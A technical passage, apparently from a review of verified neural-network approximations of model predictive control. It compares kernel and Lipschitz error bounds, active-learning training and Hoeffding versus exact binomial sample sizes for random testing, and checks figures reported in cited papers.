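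For example, with the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and two samples 0.1 apart, the power function at the midpoint is P ≈ 0.0018, so a law with norm at most 10 has an error of at most 0.018 there. With this kernel, a norm of at most 10 also implies a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. The best possible bound at the midpoint from that constant alone is 10 · 0.05 = 0.5, about 28 times as large. Halving the spacing divides the kernel bound by four and the Lipschitz bound by two.

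Tokmak and colleagues' algorithm, ALKIA-X, divides the domain into cubes and adapts their size until the bound is below the chosen tolerance everywhere. In each cube it interpolates only between the 2ⁿ corners, which keeps the controller fast. They assume that P is largest at the centre of a cube, so the algorithm needs to check only one point per cube.

ALKIA-X took 9 hours to approximate the MPC for Hertneck and colleagues' reactor. The resulting controller runs in less than 50 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for their network. Approximating an MPC for a medical plasma device took 66 hours, and the resulting controller needs 33 MB of memory and runs in 100 microseconds.

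The weak point of the guarantee is the norm of the control law. Samples give only a lower bound on this norm, because the interpolant's norm never exceeds it. Estimating a Lipschitz constant from sampled slopes has the same problem. Tokmak and colleagues extrapolate from the norms of interpolants, a step they call heuristic.

For many MPC laws, the norm does not exist. A law usually has a kink wherever a constraint becomes active, but every function in the Gaussian kernel's RKHS is infinitely differentiable. Matérn kernels have adjustable smoothness and allow rougher functions, but with three or more states, even the RKHS of the roughest one excludes laws with a kink along a surface. As the samples become denser around such a kink, the interpolant's norm grows without limit, so there is no finite value to extrapolate to. With a Matérn kernel, the premise can still hold in cubes that contain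 no kink.

Alsmeier and colleagues present their certificate as having the advantage that it does not require the law to belong to an RKHS with a known norm bound. It requires a proved Lipschitz constant instead, which at least exists for a law with kinks.

### Training on the largest error

Bemporad's active-learning algorithm repeatedly searches for the state with the largest error and adds it to the training data. It needs far fewer samples than ordinary training to reach a small worst-case error. He tested it on a linear MPC law with four variables: two states, the target value for the output, and the previous input. The input may change by at most 0.5 per step, so its permitted range at each step is 1.0 wide.

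| Training | Samples | Largest error found | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 100,000 random | 0.399 | 70 s |
| Smooth maximum error | 100,000 random | 0.398 | 79 s |
| Active learning | 1,000 spread out, 1,000 chosen by search | 0.065 | 1,948 s |

The improvement came from the choice of samples. With random samples, minimising the largest error instead of the mean made almost no difference, presumably because the samples missed the states where the error was large.

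Bemporad limited each search to 2,000 evaluations, too few to prove that 0.065 is the true maximum, which a guarantee would require. The domain has a volume of 6 · 6 · 2 · 5 = 360. A four-dimensional ball of radius r has volume π²r⁴/2, so 2,000 balls can cover this domain only if r is at least 0.437. Some state is therefore at least that far from every state evaluated in the final search. Even if L_κ and L_NN summed to only 1, the Lipschitz argument would allow the error there to be about 0.44 higher than at the nearest evaluated state.

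Training does not have to reach an optimum. A poor fit makes the final error larger but does not invalidate a proof of the error bound. For a linear MPC law and a ReLU network, the designer can prove a bound by replacing the last search with a MILP, as Li and You did for their 177-parameter network.

That substitution does not work directly for Bemporad's controller, because it is not piecewise affine. He blends the network N(x) with w(x), the affine law that the MPC follows when no constraint is active:

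κ_NN(x) = b(x)w(x) + (1 − b(x))N(x),

and then clips the result to the input limits. The function b equals 1 in the region where no constraint is active and falls to zero outside it. This makes the error exactly zero in the unconstrained region, which helps with convergence to the origin. But the products of b with w and N are quadratic in the state, so linear constraints cannot describe them exactly. A designer who wants both accuracy near the origin and a MILP proof could add w(x) to the network's output instead, which keeps the controller piecewise affine. The network would then have to learn to output zero near the origin.

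### How many random tests are enough

Hertneck and colleagues test the network on random trajectories and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability that a new trajectory fails. If the network does not pass, they collect more training data and try again.

Suppose the designer draws N starting states independently from some distribution. Let I be 1 if the error stays within its budget along the whole trajectory and 0 otherwise. Let p be the true probability of passing and p̂ the fraction of tests passed. The designer wants to know how likely it is that p̂ exceeds p by some margin ε or more. (In this derivation, ε is a margin on a probability, not an error in the input, and δ is a risk, not a covering radius.) For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

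P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−sNε) · (E[e^(s(I − p))])^N.

Because I lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expectation by e^(s²/8). The exponent is then at most −sNε + Ns²/8, which is smallest at s = 4ε, so

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2Nε²).

If the designer accepts a risk δ of a misleading result, it is enough that e^(−2Nε²) ≤ δ, or

N ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 6.908/0.0002, or about 34,500 tests. If 99.9% of them pass, the designer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that at least 98.9% of starting states drawn from the same distribution would pass.

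The number of tests does not depend on the number of states. For the reactor studied by Alsmeier and colleagues, checking the error along 34,500 trajectories of 160 steps would take about 32 hours on one processor thread, similar to the 37 hours needed to label their training grid. With twelve states, the tests would take longer only because each MPC problem would be harder to solve.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more tests than necessary when failures are rare. If the true failure probability is at least q, the chance that N tests all pass is at most (1 − q)^N. For q = 0.01, this falls below 0.001 at N = 688, so 688 tests without a failure establish a pass rate of at least 99% with 99.9% confidence. For Hertneck and colleagues' results, an exact binomial calculation raises the guaranteed pass rate from 99% to about 99.8%.

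The difference matters in Ganguly and colleagues' second example, which requires a pass rate of 99% at 99% confidence. In 50,000 tests, 99.35% passed. The Hoeffding margin is √(ln(100)/100,000) ≈ 0.0068, so the inequality guarantees only 98.67%, although the paper reports that the network met the requirement. An exact binomial calculation gives about 99.2%, so the conclusion is right but does not follow from the inequality.

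In the paper's first example, 98.95% of the tests passed, meaning that the error stayed below the tolerance of 0.1 along the trajectory. If the roughly 525 failures were due to errors above that tolerance, the uniform error cannot be the listed 0.09, which would then be only the largest error at the test points.

Counting the states along one trajectory as separate tests can invalidate the calculation, because those states depend on each other. A trajectory counts as one test however many states it contains. Retraining until a network passes can also invalidate the calculation, because each attempt is another chance for a bad network to pass by luck. With ten attempts and fresh tests each time, the risk of accepting a bad network can be up to ten times δ. Using δ = 0.0001 for each attempt keeps the total risk to at most 0.001 and raises the number of tests per attempt to about 46,000.

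### Is a small failure probability enough?

Random testing requires no assumptions about the shape of the reference law or the network. It works for laws with jumps and doesn't require an estimate of the feasible set's boundary. Testers can also draw starting states from the distribution expected in operation, so a large error in a region the system never reaches does not count against the network. A small, known failure rate may be acceptable for a machine whose sensors and motors also fail occasionally.

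A passed test can also guarantee behavior after the simulation ends. If the error stays within its allowed bound until the state enters a region where a proven linear law takes over, the robust MPC proof covers the whole trajectory. A simulation that stops before the state reaches that region gives no guarantee for later steps.

But a pass rate of 99% allows one failure in every hundred starts. A fleet of 1,000 machines that each start once a day could have ten failures a day without contradicting the guarantee. Showing with 99.9% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million takes about 6.9 million tests, even if none fails.

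The guarantee also depends on the distribution of starting states. If the controller fails with probability q in the tests, and no starting state is more than M times as likely in operation as in the tests, then the failure probability in operation is at most Mq. If a plant always starts in a corner that contained 1% of the test states, M is at least 100. The controller could then fail from every starting state in operation, even with a proved failure probability of 1% in the tests.

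An attacker can choose the worst case. In Hertneck and colleagues' test, about one starting state in 780 failed, so an attacker with a copy of the controller and the model would need about 780 random simulations on average to find a failure. A search that follows increasing errors, as Bemporad's does, might find one much sooner. Ganguly and colleagues simulate several random disturbance sequences from each starting state, but an attacker who can disturb the system as it runs can choose a sequence that random draws would almost never produce.
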